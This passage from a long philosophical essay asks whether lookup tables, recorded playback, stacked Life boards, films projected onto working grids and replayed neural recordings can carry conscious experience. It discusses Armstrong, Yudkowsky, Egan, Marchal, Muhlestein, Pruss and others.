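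The shuffle does change the effect of a stuck digit. In the old address, a stuck digit could affect only one light and its neighbours. No part of the new address corresponds to any particular light, so a stuck digit there sends the machine to the entry for some unrelated board, and any of the lights can go wrong.

But the shuffle doesn't change how the lights depend on one another. If we switch off the right-hand end of the flat blinker, the list gives a different address, and the entry there is the empty board. The shuffle scrambles only the addresses. The entries stored at them are ordinary boards, so the output isn't scrambled.

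The random list is also as long as the table itself. Corbin could use a short hashing program instead, but then the connection he wanted to complicate would have a short description: find the board that has this address, by trying every board if necessary, and apply the rule. So the hash serves his purpose only if it is a second gigantic table.

### Armstrong's polynomials

Two weeks earlier, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong had tried to make Corbin's idea precise. His model uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of something. A million zeros in a row have very low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

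Armstrong uses a finite set of polynomials to stand for the states of a mind or a board. A table G gives each polynomial a successor and satisfies a simple rule R, that the successor of a polynomial of degree n has degree n − 1. Differentiation satisfies this rule, as when it takes x³ + 2x to 3x² + 2, but G can be far more arbitrary. A hash f then replaces every polynomial with a scrambled label. The hashed table f(G) maps each polynomial's label to the label of its successor, and f(R) is R restated for the labels.

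R is easy to describe, because anyone can read off the degree of a polynomial. To describe f(R), we have to say which labels stand for cubics, which for quadratics and so on, and with a thoroughly scrambled hash there is no shorter way than to list them. Armstrong's theorem is about the ratio of the rule's complexity to the table's, which is K(R)/K(G) before the hash and K(f(R))/K(f(G)) after it, where K is Kolmogorov complexity. According to the theorem, the second ratio can be arbitrarily larger than the first. Armstrong gives no proof, and says he hasn't calculated it but it seems obvious.

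A rough count supports him. For a million polynomials spread evenly over eight degrees, an arbitrary table that obeys the rule needs some 17 to 20 million bits, with or without the hash. Without the hash, the rule can be stated in a sentence. After a random hash, the degrees must also be recorded, which takes three bits per label, or three million bits in all. The rule's share of the total rises from almost nothing to about 15 per cent, and the contrast grows without limit as the sets get larger.

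Armstrong asks us to treat G as the full workings of consciousness and R as some simple feature of it, such as learning from experience. That feature is no longer simple in the hashed version, so an explanation of consciousness is not equivalent to a lookup table that is equivalent to it under a hash, "especially from our point of view". Armstrong seems to concede the main point with that last phrase. The model shows that nobody could learn anything about a mind by studying its hashed table. But the length of our descriptions doesn't obviously bear on whether the hashed system has experience.

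Armstrong's model also differs from Corbin's machine. Corbin noticed this but thought the two might be equivalent. Corbin's table stores ordinary states and only looks them up in an unusual way, while Armstrong hashes the states themselves. On a Life board built to Armstrong's plan, the lights would show scrambled patterns, and nobody would see a blinker. Switching off one light would change the board's label to that of an unrelated board, so the whole display could change at the next step. Such a board would fail Chalmers's requirement of one component for each cell, at least if the components are the lights. Corbin's board, which shows the blinker as usual, still meets it.

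Corbin also questioned Armstrong's assumption that G is very complex before anyone has hashed it. For Life, he was right to question it, because a program of a few lines can print the whole-board table for a board of any size. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny, however many entries it has.

Mahoney (2008), in *A model of consciousness*, had already used Kolmogorov complexity in the same SL4 discussion, for a different purpose. He models a stream of experience as a series of states in which each step adds a little information and loses less. Only the states count, so the gels qualify if the lights do, and Mahoney accepts that people have experiences simply because the numbers that encode their states exist. This is close to the view Corbin was trying to avoid. The model also fits poorly with a sealed Life board, where each generation determines the next but many different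 boards can have the same successor. Such a board tends to lose information, so under Mahoney's model its time would run backwards.

### Where did the table come from?

The same spring, in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered whether the giant lookup table (GLUT) could be a zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Under his Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle (GAZP), anyone who traces talk about consciousness back to its source will generally find consciousness there.

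His table, like Block's, maps inputs to outputs. It would need 850²⁰⁰, or about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵, entries to cover conversations of twenty ten-word remarks in the 850 words of Basic English. A Life board of 45 by 45 cells has more possible states than that.

Yudkowsky couldn't recall anyone who claimed that such a table was conscious, though one of the first readers to comment said he had no problem with the idea. In the essay, a functionalist explains that the table has the wrong pattern of levers. It forms no beliefs about beliefs and has no model of itself. Yet the body it controls writes philosophy papers about consciousness, and Yudkowsky asks where the papers come from.

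It would be an astonishing coincidence if a table with that many entries matched a human being, so Yudkowsky asks what made it match. The obvious answer is that somebody computed the entries from a specification of a human brain, which would have brought countless people into existence, many of them in agony. The table is then like a mobile phone, where the words about consciousness come from somebody at the other end. If someone produced every possible table and picked out the one that matched, the consciousness was in whatever did the picking. If a philosopher stipulates that a random draw produced the right table, the match comes from the philosopher. If the match really did happen by pure chance, Yudkowsky offers only his opinion, which is that the table wouldn't be conscious because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

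This explains the papers very well, but it less clearly settles whether anything is felt while the table is in use. A phone call has someone at the other end during the call, whereas the people who lived while the table was being filled may be long gone.

The argument fits playback best among Corbin's cases. The gels show a woman praising her coffee because a computed board once showed her doing so and somebody copied it. She was part of that original computation, and she may have smelled the coffee then.

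It fits the whole-board table badly. To work out what a person would say after nineteen remarks, a programmer presumably has to simulate her through the conversation. To fill in the whole-board table, he only has to apply the rule once to each possible board, in any order he likes. He never simulates anyone's morning, so nobody smells coffee while he works, unless single steps scattered at random among all the others add up to an experience. The finished table contains nothing specific to this woman, since it would work equally well for a blinker or an empty board. When she praises the coffee, the remark traces back through the earlier boards to the first pattern of lights. So by Yudkowsky's own method, we find her on the board and not in the history of the table. We also find her there when the rule drives the lights, which is another reason to class macrocausality with microcausality.

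### Computed and looked-up cells on one board

Each of Corbin's three cases uses one method for the whole board. A post to the Everything list on 3 August 1999, signed "Hal" and evidently by Finney, had already discussed mixing methods. Finney starts with a table that takes a Turing machine's input tape as an index and returns the finished output tape, after a delay if necessary to match the machine's speed. For cases between the machine and the table, he turns to a suggestion by Hans Moravec. Some programs for running cellular automata, such as Gosper's Hashlife, look up stored patches of cells and compute the others. If the patches grow until one table covers everything, those who deny that the table is conscious have to say at what patch size consciousness disappears, and whether it does so gradually or suddenly.

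These patches come from tables that respond to whatever is on the board, whereas Kory Heath mixed computed cells with a recording in November 2008, in an Everything thread that began with Marchal's *MGA 2* (2008). Heath imagines running a Life universe whose creatures any ordinary mechanist would call conscious, and storing the state of every bit at every tick. Copying the stored bits back onto the grid, one generation after another, seems to him no more likely to produce consciousness than flipping through a very large picture book. He then imagines running the universe again from the same start, with the program taking the next state of some percentage of the cells from the stored run instead of computing it from their neighbours. If the proportion is a half, some creature will probably have half the cells of its brain computed and half looked up, and Heath asks what the status of its consciousness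 is.

Brent Meeker thought the distinction made no difference. He pointed out that even in an ordinary run, adjacent cells don't physically turn one another on and off, because the program does that through the memory and processor. He therefore saw no reason why it should matter whether gates in the processor or a huge table determine the next state. Marchal agreed. This seems right as a defence of the neighbourhood table, or even of the whole-board table. But what Heath calls a lookup table is a recording, and the program uses the clock to find its place in it. Cells in the recorded half of Heath's creature therefore don't affect their neighbours even indirectly, as they do in an ordinary run.

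Jason Resch sided with Heath. He argued that a stored string of bits has no meaning of its own because it can be interpreted in infinitely many ways, whereas a running program's rules give its bits a meaning. Meeker replied that the recording could get its meaning from the computation that produced it, much as the remarks in Yudkowsky's table come from whoever computed it. Stathis Papaioannou asked what was wrong with saying that the looked-up run is conscious too, since this would avoid a creature that is half zombie.

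Heath answered that even if running the universe a second time would produce a second experience of pain, he couldn't see why copying the results should. Working out whether a particular cell will be on after a trillion steps takes an enormous computation, but if we have stored the answer, reading it doesn't repeat the computation.

Meeker had a better objection to this than his first one. Suppose the recorder compresses the run until the recording is no bigger than the Life program and the starting pattern together. To play it back, the machine would more or less have to run Life again, so whether playback involves computation depends on how the recording is stored. Even so, the computation would happen in the player, where the cells of a hidden board affect one another, and a light that someone switched off would still come back on at its scheduled time.

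## Stored runs and stacked boards (2005 onward)

Corbin feared that anyone who grants experience to playback will end up granting it to clouds of dust. The dust comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which Paul Durham experiments on a Copy, a computer model of his own brain and body. He runs the Copy out of order, so that its mental state jumps ahead by ten seconds and the computer then works out the intervening states backwards. Egan wanted the scene to dramatise the idea that a mind's experience doesn't depend on how its states are arranged in time or space. According to dust theory, the states could be scattered across the universe, with nobody computing them, and still make up a life.

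The experiment is less radical than it looks. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan admits that the jump is almost certainly impossible, because the computer would have to work out thousands of states in between. He suggests that it could first compute them in some obscure code and then produce them in their ordinary form. But then the Copy's ten seconds have already run once in the right order, with each state leading to the next, so a sceptic can say that the Copy had its experience during that run and that the scrambled version added nothing. Egan also agrees that Durham's experiments prove nothing, since the Copy's initial state determines its final one, including its memories, however the computer gets there.

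Running a mind backwards is even harder. In July 2005 Hal Finney pointed out on the Everything list that specifying a final state seems to take far more information than specifying an initial one, given physics like ours. On a Life board, the final state isn't enough to reconstruct the run. An empty board may have come from a board with one live cell, or two, or none, so a machine can show a run in reverse only if it has a recording.

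### A stack of disks

The same Everything thread contains a version of the puzzle that replaces time with height. A correspondent named Pete imagined playing Life with black disks for live cells and white disks for dead ones, laying each generation on top of the last. If the pattern contains a self-aware being, does it have its experiences only while he is laying the disks, or does the finished stack have them permanently?

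Corbin answered in *Re: The Time Deniers* that the layers are not causally connected and no information flows between them. He admitted that this leaves open why a causal connection should matter, but argued that without that requirement, a conscious stack would stay conscious even if its layers were moved light years apart, each turned at random, cut in half and dispersed among the galaxies. He asked what could be done to the stack that would make it *not* conscious. He found it absurd that random patches of dust could give anyone a life, so he held that consciousness requires causal connection.

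Corbin treats Pete's layers like his own gels, which somebody painted in advance, but Pete has to look at the top layer to know where the next black disks go. If the top layer is a flat blinker and someone swaps its right-hand black disk for a white one before Pete continues, he will lay 25 white disks. Making the same swap in that layer after the stack is finished changes nothing above it. So while the stack is growing, its layers are connected in the way Corbin requires, and the process differs from an ordinary run only because nobody removes the old generations. By his own criterion, the experience occurs while Pete lays the disks, and the finished stack is a record of it.

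Another member of the list asked why causal connection should matter to a mind that has no contact with the outside. He imagined an archaeologist who finds an ancient computer with an AI on it, but no manual, screen or keyboard. If the archaeologist managed to turn it on, the AI would presumably run as it always had. This is a good reason to think that a mind doesn't need anyone to interpret it, but not that it can do without causal connection, because the computer's states still cause one another.

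Egan answers more directly that causality is nothing more than the correlations between states. Pete's finished stack has those correlations, since every layer is what the rule gives for the layer below. But a blinker stack also fits the rule when read from the top down, so its correlations don't determine which way the causation goes. And people who reduce causation to regularities usually mean regularities that hold generally. On a board that the rule drives, the rule holds for whatever pattern somebody puts there, but disks can be stacked in any pattern, and most possible stacks break the rule. So even someone who shares Egan's view of causality can distinguish the board from the stack.

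### Simulation, playback, data at rest, scattered data

Corbin moves from the stack to the galaxies in a few sentences. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* makes the same move more gradually, over four scenarios.

1. A computer calculates each frame of the mind's run.
2. The computer loads the recorded frames instead.
3. The frames stay on the hard disk, and nobody loads them.
4. Each frame is on a different disk, and the disks move apart until they are in different galaxies.

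Having tentatively accepted playback, the author struggles to say what is special about working memory, since a hard disk holds all the same frames. The author's intuition fails at this point, but with effort the author can just about imagine a person on the disk whose time runs through the disk's space. If the disks are far apart, the author finds consciousness hard to believe in but can't say why distance should matter when the frames were already separate.

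Corbin's requirement blocks the first step, from simulation to playback, because the frames in a playback no longer affect one another. The later steps remove no further causal connection between frames, so someone who has accepted playback has trouble finding a place to stop.

The author finds it odd that consciousness should need the automaton's rule to be applied, since the rule is very simple and looks nothing like what goes on in a brain. Perhaps the relevant processing is in the large patterns on the grid, but playback removes that too. In a recording, a simulated neuron doesn't make its neighbour fire, just as one recorded cell doesn't switch on another. The author also suggests recording every transistor in the computer while it applies the rule, and replaying that. This adds detail to the recording but doesn't make one state depend on another, since the transistors' states now come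 from storage as well.

A person who accepts playback on Maudlin's principle, that the same physical activity brings the same experience, can draw a different line, between playing a recording and storing it. Memory that goes through the recorded states is active in the way the original memory was, and a disk at rest is not. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The conscious tape* takes roughly this position. When another commenter suggested that a tape with a complete log of a conscious machine's computation would itself be conscious, he replied that a full trace of a program isn't the program, but that a second machine replaying the tape would reproduce the consciousness. Corbin was therefore wrong that giving weight to playback leads straight to dust, since it does so only for people who accept playback because they think the information in the frames is enough.

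Even they can reject the last step. *Dust*, an online critique of the novel, considers a universe reduced to a zero and a one. A suitable change of coordinates would turn these into any sequence of states, but the coordinates would then contain all the information that used to be in the sequence. Finding those coordinates would take a computation as sophisticated as the one dust theory was supposed to avoid. The same objection can be made to Putnam's way of finding a computation in a rock.

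The objection has little effect on scattered frames. Suppose Pete stacks seven generations of a blinker, and someone sends each layer to a different galaxy. Anyone who collected the layers could put them back in order by applying the rule, because a flat layer has to follow an upright one. Now suppose someone separates the layers into 175 loose disks, 21 of them black. The disks can form seven layers in about 7 × 10²⁶ ways, and nothing about the heap favours the blinker, so whoever rebuilds the run has to supply the pattern. This gives Corbin an answer to his question about what could be done to the stack, though much later in the slide than he wanted.

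Defenders of dust theory can reply that only an outside observer needs instructions for finding the mind, and that a mind sealed off from the outside doesn't need an observer. But if nobody has to pick out the blinker for it to be there, the same is true of every other arrangement, and the heap contains all of them equally.

### Life's rule along a dimension of space

Corbin said the stack forced him to admit that "something like time" must play a role, and he then made causal connection his requirement. These are different requirements, and Pruss (2024) separates them with an example in *Computationalism and subjective time*.

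The philosopher Alexander Pruss describes a three-dimensional world with two kinds of particle, E (empty) and F (full), which stand for Life's dead and live cells. Each particle has eight neighbours at its own height and instantly causes a particle directly above it. Life's rule determines the new particle's kind. Once one layer appears, it produces the next, and so on without end, all in the same instant, and then all the particles vanish.

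Life can run any program, so Pruss argues that a computational theory of mind must allow for a conscious life in this column. From the inside, that conscious life would have a past and a future, running up the vertical axis, but all of it would happen at a single moment of its world's time.

A picture of Pruss's column could be indistinguishable from a picture of Pete's stack. But if the column's bottom layer had been a flat blinker without its right-hand end, every layer above it would have been empty at that same instant, whereas changing a disk in the finished stack affects only that disk. Playing back the stack takes time, but its frames don't produce one another. In Pruss's column, each layer produces the one above it without any time passing, and the column meets Corbin's criterion as he stated it.

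A comment on *Timeless Causality*, another LessWrong post, objects that if causation doesn't need time, one could build a detailed static model of a universe with the necessary causal structure instead of simulating it. Pruss's example suggests that the parts of such a model would have to cause one another, as his particles do by stipulation. Neither stacking disks nor drawing arrows between them would make one disk cause another.

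We can avoid Pruss's conclusion by stipulating that the steps of a computation must follow one another in time. He thinks this would be ad hoc for a computationalist and that it's better to accept that a mind's inner time need have nothing to do with time outside it. But there is a little more reason for the stipulation than he allows, because Chalmers's definition of implementation requires a system to go from one state into another, and nothing in the column changes its state. Each particle appears in a different place and perishes. To count the column as a computation, we have to treat successive heights as successive times, which is the point in dispute.

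A theory of consciousness might also give its own reason for a requirement about time. If the theory is right, the requirement is not an arbitrary addition. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) argues that two systems can behave identically at one level of description and differ at lower levels. Experience could then be purely functional and still depend on what is computed, when, and how.

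### Accepting the consequence

Some people accept the conclusion at the end of this slide. *Time panpsychism and substrate independence* starts with an alien who simulates a whole community and records everything one member, Mary, thinks and does. The alien then reruns the simulation, inserting the recording instead of computing her. Everyone else reacts to her as before. The author thinks that calling the second Mary unconscious would make her a zombie, which he regards as incoherent, but saying that she is conscious twice also seems foolish to him.

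He responds by denying that Mary is conscious *during* either run. On his view, there is such a thing as being Mary, just as there is a certain digit at any given place in pi, whether or not anyone has worked it out. The later states of a Life board are likewise "already there" once we have the starting pattern and the rule. He concludes that every conceivable conscious state exists, but calls this belief nearly delusional and says he isn't fully convinced of it.

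The argument goes wrong when it invokes zombies. As a commenter points out, the zombies that materialists reject are atom-for-atom copies of conscious people. The second Mary isn't such a copy, because a recording drives her, even though she behaves like the first Mary. Anyone can deny that she is conscious without believing in zombies, so the argument hasn't yet shown that Mary exists outside time. The same commenter would treat the conclusion as a refutation of the reasoning behind it.

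Regehr arrives at a similar view from Hashlife. If a program may skip some steps of a simulated world, he sees only a difference of degree between that and going directly from the first state to the last, and then it seems unnecessary to run anything. Of the explanations he considers, he prefers the one on which every system that mathematics can describe already exists. (Marchal also uses recordings to question whether physical reality is fundamental, by a different argument.)

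Egan doesn't take dust theory very seriously, although he knows of no convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He objects that our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, there would be billions of times more arrangements in which those observers were surrounded by chaos than arrangements with uniform laws. We should therefore expect to see chaos, but we don't. Regehr's view avoids this objection only because he assumes, in passing, that complicated worlds are somehow less common than simple ones. One of his readers doubts this, because a list of all possible worlds would presumably contain far more complicated worlds than simple ones.

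### Would anything still matter?

Corbin's warning that nothing would matter is wrong about someone who believes that playing a recording produces experience but storing it on a disk does not. This belief gives her more to worry about, because every playback of a recorded torture may hurt someone.

Granting experience to the disk at rest changes what she should worry about. If the victim's time runs from frame to frame, the recording contains the same few minutes of pain whether the disk lasts a day or a century, and playing it adds nothing. Making the recording would still matter a great deal, but repeating a simulation would matter less. Repetition can happen in Time Warp, a scheme Regehr describes in which processors run ahead of one another and sometimes have to go back and redo their work. A simulated person might then suffer the same injury twice, and by Corbin's criterion both injuries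 are real. But if a stored run already has its experience, an exact repetition might be no worse than a second copy of the disk.

Concern looks pointless only on the most extreme view, where experiences exist whether or not anybody does anything to produce them. A commenter on the essay about Mary said that if all moments have already happened, it doesn't really matter what we do. In the discussion of *The conscious tape*, a reader asked whether he would have to switch on a dormant machine that contained a mind. If not, he thought he might as well destroy it, since the abstract machine would go on existing and wouldn't notice. Someone suggested he replace the machine with a comatose human. The same reasoning would then permit killing the patient, which is a strong reason to distrust it even for someone who likes dust theory.

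When readers ask why his characters still pursue their goals, Egan replies that many people would, given human nature. That is probably true, but it doesn't give the characters a reason to. A better reply appears in the comments on Regehr's post. If someone punches you and asks whether it hurt, saying that the multiverse contains all possible punches that hurt doesn't answer a question about this one. In the same way, a person who holds back a punch spares the man in front of him, whatever other experiences exist in the dust. Corbin's conclusion is a problem for people who care only about which experiences exist in total, but not for those who care about what they do to particular others.

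Even people who care only about totals may be able to avoid this problem if some experiences count for more than others. Corbin mentioned this idea in 2005, noting that scattering the layers might reduce their "measure", roughly how much they contribute to the experiences that exist. A commenter on the essay about Mary similarly argues that running an automaton still matters because it affects how many worlds contain a given experience, though he admits he is confused about how this works. Believers in dust need some such weighting anyway to explain why they find themselves in an orderly world. But a weighting that depends only on how simple a world's laws are would make our world likely without making anyone's choices in it matter more. Nobody in these discussions explains how switching off a torturer's computer would change the weights, either.

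## Projecting a recording onto a working grid (2008–2025)

A recording can also send signals to a machine that is still switched on. Bruno Marchal's movie graph argument starts with a machine whose parts have failed and uses a film to make up for them. Michael Muhlestein later imagined projecting a film onto a Life board whose cells all work. Three researchers in Berlin and Tartu then replayed a recording into a simulated network of neurons so that the replay sometimes changed nothing.

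### Lucky rays

Marchal restated his 1988 argument in three messages to the Everything list in November 2008. He wants to show that mechanism conflicts with the view that consciousness supervenes on physical activity. Mechanism is the view that a person would survive having her brain replaced by a computer that runs the right computations.

Marchal (2008), in *MGA 1*, describes Alice, who has had an artificial brain since childhood and is sitting a mathematics exam. At 3:17 one of her logic gates fails to send a bit to the next gate. By a very unlikely coincidence, a particle from an explosion a billion light years away hits the second gate at that moment and has the same effect as the missing bit. Marchal then lets 2,440 gates fail, and finally all of them, throughout the exam, with the particles always arriving on time. Alice passes, a last burst repairs her brain, and she tells her mother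 that she thought the problem was easy at first but then spotted a trap in it.

Marchal thinks that anyone who accepts both views must say Alice was conscious during the exam. He relies on the idea, which he credits to Daniel Dennett, that the elementary parts of a mind know nothing. A gate responds to the bit it receives and can't register where the bit came from.

Russell Standish, a mathematician on the list, agreed that Alice was conscious and said that her consciousness supervened on the rays for that hour. He compared her luck to a tornado assembling a conscious computer in a junkyard. But the parts of that computer would affect one another, whereas the rays only hide that Alice's parts have stopped doing so.

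Jason Resch was less sure. He imagined Alice's gates disconnected and spread over a field, with a ray triggering each at the right time, and thought nobody would call the field conscious. Marchal agreed about the field but said Alice's case was different, because the rays fix her gates "in a genuine way". His reply seems wrong once all the gates are broken, because a ray that triggers the second gate doesn't restore the first gate's influence on it. Alice's gates are then as isolated as the ones in the field, so a mechanist can reject the argument here, before any film appears.

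### From a film to nothing

In his second message, Marchal replaces the lucky rays with a film. Alice is now dreaming of a caterpillar on a mushroom, so her brain needs almost no input or output. Her brain is a flat circuit of logic gates between two sheets of glass, with beams of light for wires. Marchal films the circuit during the dream, resets it, and projects the film onto it as it runs again. Wherever a gate has broken, the projected light supplies the missing signal. If the rays kept Alice conscious, the film should too, even when every gate is broken and the film supplies every signal.

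Marchal (2008), in *MGA 3*, then argues against the film in two ways. The first uses the principle that a process can do without any part it doesn't use. If Alice never uses three particular neurons in an exam, she can sit it without them. Likewise, a hole in the screen doesn't change the rest of the picture, so the screen isn't needed. A hole in the film doesn't change anything outside the hole either, so the film can be removed too, and the projector runs without it. In the second, people on a planet set up the frames along a railway, with a lamp behind each, and watch from a moving train. The train can be empty, so it isn't needed, and then the lamps aren't needed either, which means Alice's dream would depend on a strip of film that does nothing.

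Marchal concludes that consciousness doesn't supervene on physical activity. Since he keeps mechanism, he attaches consciousness to the computation as a mathematical object and hopes to explain physics from there. Maudlin faced much the same conflict with his machine Olympia and gave up the claim that computation is enough for experience. Stathis Papaioannou remarked that Marchal's choice is the less common one.

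Neither way of removing the film works against someone who thinks that the projection itself produces the dream. Unlike the three unused neurons, which do nothing during the exam, a patch of the projected picture lights up and goes dark. Cutting it out removes some of the activity on which the dream is supposed to depend, even though the patch, like every patch in a film, has no effect on the others. The railway differs even more from a projection, because the frames beside the track only appear to change to someone on the train, whereas a spot on the screen really does go from dark to light.

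In *The MGA revisited*, a later thread on the same list, LizR (2015) asked about this step, since a projected film doesn't seem inert. Standish answered that motion is relative. If a machine only goes through a fixed sequence, we can keep it still and move the observer so that everything looks the same. Consciousness would then depend on how the observer moves, which would be absurd. Bruce Kellett replied that only the states matter and the observer's motion is irrelevant. That avoids the absurdity but implies that a film has experiences even when it isn't being projected. Brent Meeker objected to cutting Alice off at all, because he thinks a conscious being must be conscious of a world in which it could act. He allowed that the world could be simulated along with her.

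In his first reply to Marchal, Standish raises his own reservation that everything changes if the story takes place in a multiverse. He presumably means that the alternatives a recording leaves out would then really happen in other branches.

Marchal remarks that the parts of the film don't cause one another, so it can't be said to compute anything physically. He thinks a mechanist can't use this to stop the argument, because idle machinery like Olympia's could give the film the right responses to other inputs. But such machinery still wouldn't make one part of the film affect another on the night of the dream.

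### Woody smells a rose

Muhlestein borrowed Marchal's idea of projecting a film but wasn't persuaded by Marchal's conclusions. In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (2013), he moves the projection to a Life board that still works.

The mind on the board is Woody, an emulation of a friend's brain, with a simulated body and surroundings. The experimenters save the complete state of the computer, then ask Woody whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything, while feeding in the signals for a scent of roses. He says he is conscious and smells a lovely rose. Whenever the program needs a random number, it takes one from a table prepared in advance, so every run from the saved state with the same inputs is identical. Muhlestein notes that nobody could make a living brain repeat itself like this.

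Each cell of Woody's board has detectors for light from its eight neighbours, a logic unit that applies Life's rule, and a lamp that shows the result. A clock makes the cells read their detectors only after the lamps have settled. The experimenters film a run, reset the board, and run it again with the film projected onto it in exact alignment. Every logic unit still computes its cell's next state from the detectors. Every lamp agrees with the film, and Woody gives the same answer about the rose.

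The projection still changes what would happen if something went differently. Some of the light that falls on a cell scatters into its neighbours' detectors, so a cell that the film lights up can no longer signal that it is off. On the small board, suppose someone switches off the right-hand end of a flat blinker while the film is running. The next board would be empty without the film, but with it the neighbours still detect light from that cell, so the upright blinker appears anyway.

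Muhlestein says that this definitely removes the board's counterfactual sensitivity. He is right by his own standard, which counts a system as fully sensitive only if all its components can work as designed for any valid input. But a projected board keeps much more of its organisation than a board on playback, because the film can only add light. If someone switches on an extra cell above the centre of the flat blinker, the neighbours respond normally, and the next board has seven live cells, as the rule requires. In each frame the film lights three cells with eight neighbours each, so it fixes 24 of the board's 200 connections and leaves the other 176 working.

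### The input checker

Someone who thinks experience requires full counterfactual sensitivity would have to say that Woody stops smelling the rose when the projector comes on. Muhlestein makes this harder to believe by adding an input checker, which compares the incoming signals with the original ones and switches off the projector if they differ. The system as a whole can now handle any input, so on this view Woody's experience should come back. Yet the checker is far from the cells and does nothing to them as long as the inputs match.

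He then replaces the checker with an accident of the setup or a promise. In the first case, the experimenters can't reach the switch for changing the inputs without first turning off the projector. In the second, they have promised to turn the projector off in time, so how conscious Woody is would depend on how well they keep their promises.

Chalmers can avoid this problem because he requires the right response to every change in the cells as well as to every input. The checker monitors only the input. If someone switches off a cell in the middle of the board, the projector stays on and hides the change, so by Chalmers's definition the checker has not restored the computation. The checker would make no difference to the coffee board, which has no input. But an engineer could easily build a checker that monitors all the cells and turns off the projector when any of them differs from the film,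 and Muhlestein's question would then be as hard as before.

### Two sources of light

Muhlestein's argument depends on his claim that the film leaves the local information flows and causal interactions unchanged. One objection is that the projector adds light to the board, which he answers in a note by adjusting the brightness to keep the total the same. When the projector is off, each lamp gives four times as much light as a detector needs. When it is on, the lamp and the projector each give twice as much as a detector needs. The detectors take a reading only after the two lights have mixed. Since photons of the same wavelength are identical, he says, there is no fact about which of them carried the signal.

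This doesn't show that the causes are the same. Before the film was projected, a detector read "on" because of a neighbour's lamp and would have read "off" without it. Now the lamp and the film are each enough to produce the reading, so neither is necessary. The photons may be identical, but they come from different places, and a shade over the lamp would halve the light.

It is natural to say that the lamp still contributes to the reading, because its light reaches the detector and would have been enough to produce it. A stricter test counts something as a cause only if the effect wouldn't have happened without it. By that test neither the lamp nor the film causes the reading, and the detector would be responding to nothing in particular, so the test is too strict for cases with two sufficient causes. If the lamp does contribute, then Woody's cells still act on one another under the projector,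 which supports Muhlestein's opinion that the projector wouldn't take away the smell.

His claim about information is harder to defend. A reading carries information about a lamp only if it would have been different with the lamp off, and this is no longer true of the readings that the film fixes. The dark cells are unaffected, since a neighbour's lamp could still turn a dark reading into a lit one.

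### Disconnecting the lamps

Muhlestein lists several variants and leaves most for the reader to think through. In one, the film falls on only a few cells, and all other connections work normally. In another, each cell has a shutter instead of a lamp and signals "on" by opening it to let in light from outside. If the projector lights only the cells that were on in the recording, a cell can still signal "off" by closing its shutter, but a cell that was off in the recording can't signal "on". Projecting onto lamps has the opposite effect. The shutters also avoid the problem of two sufficient causes, because every lit signal needs both the cell and the film.

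He then disconnects the lamps. The detectors and logic units still work, and the film makes each cell appear to signal correctly. But once all the lamps are disconnected, every detector is responding to the film, so the cells no longer cause each other's states. The board is then like the brain in Zuboff's story, where cartridges replaced the signals between pieces of brain. Every logic unit works normally here too, so that can't be enough to show that a computation is intact.

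Muhlestein's next step is to cut the power to the cells and project onto them anyway. If he does this to the whole board, no cell responds to anything, and what remains is ordinary playback on a dead grid. (He also suggests powering off only the cells that never came on during the run.)

| Board | What a detector picks up from a neighbour | Next board if the flat blinker loses its right-hand end | Next board if a live cell is added above its centre |
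|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | its lamp | empty | seven live cells |
| Film on working cells | its lamp or the film | upright blinker | seven live cells |
| Shutters lit only where the film is on | the film, if its shutter is open | empty | upright blinker |
| All lamps disconnected | the film | upright blinker | upright blinker |
| All cells powered off | nothing reads the light | upright blinker | upright blinker |

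Another variant changes the proportion of light from each source, which connects some of these cases through small steps. Suppose a detector needs one unit of light and the film supplies two. A lamp of one unit or more can still carry a signal by itself. A dimmer lamp adds some light to the detector but can't change a reading, so it affects its neighbours no more than a disconnected lamp would. If the film is also too weak to trigger a detector alone, but the film and lamp together can, the board behaves like the one with shutters.

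### Muhlestein's conclusion

Muhlestein considers four objections. The first is that projected Woody isn't conscious because he lacks counterfactual sensitivity. Muhlestein demands to know how the system could detect this lack when all the logic units behave as before. That demand is too strong, because a condition for experience needn't be something the system can detect, just as people don't detect the firing of their own neurons.

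The second objection, which Hardcastle raised against Maudlin, is that the same reasoning would cast doubt on whether a machine can multiply six by seven. He answers with a parable about people who believe that a wonderful extra phenomenon arises whenever someone really multiplies six by seven. Blurring the line between multiplying and replaying a multiplication is a problem for these believers, but everyone still gets 42. He replies to the third objection, about the stored random numbers, that it's hard to see how freshly generated ones could make a computation feel different.

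According to the last objection, Woody ends up in the same state either way, so it doesn't matter whether he was conscious in between. Muhlestein asks us to suppose that the experimenters make all of Woody's pain sensors fire at the maximum rate for a long time. If this is only a pattern of lights, no harm is done, but if it isn't, the experimenters face a moral question. Anyone who insists on full counterfactual sensitivity would have to regard the projector as an anaesthetic and the input checker as something that stops the anaesthetic from working. The projector also couldn't spare Woody the first run, because the film is a recording of that run.

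Muhlestein sees three ways to respond. We could say that the projector ends the experience, but he thinks the explanation would then have to be non-physical. We could drop the requirement of counterfactual sensitivity, but he thinks Olympia and Bishop's pruned machines would then be conscious too. Or we could deny that computation produces experience, in which case Woody never smelled anything and the projector ended no experience. He chooses the last, and warns that an uploaded Woody who urges his friends to follow him might be describing an experience that nobody is having.

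The second option is better than Muhlestein allows, because its supporters can still require the parts to act on one another during the run. Projected Woody arguably meets this requirement, but Olympia's arm and the board with disconnected lamps don't. The third option also solves less of the puzzle than he suggests, since someone could replay a recording into a living brain.

### Replaying a brain

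In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) return to Zuboff's story with methods that neuroscientists already use on small numbers of cells. A participant sees a green light and presses a button while a machine records every neuron in her brain. They ask whether she sees green again when the machine plays the recording back into the same neurons.

The first step uses a voltage clamp, an amplifier that measures a neuron's voltage and injects the current needed to hold it at a set value. The clamp overrides all input from other neurons. The participant presses the button because her motor neurons fire as they did before. In the second step, the experimenters use light to block all the synapses, which doesn't change the firing. In the third, they cut out her visual cortex and replay the recording into both pieces. Further cuts would leave single neurons scattered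 over the world, as in Zuboff. The paper argues that anyone who accepts the first step because they think firing causes consciousness has no good reason to refuse the others.

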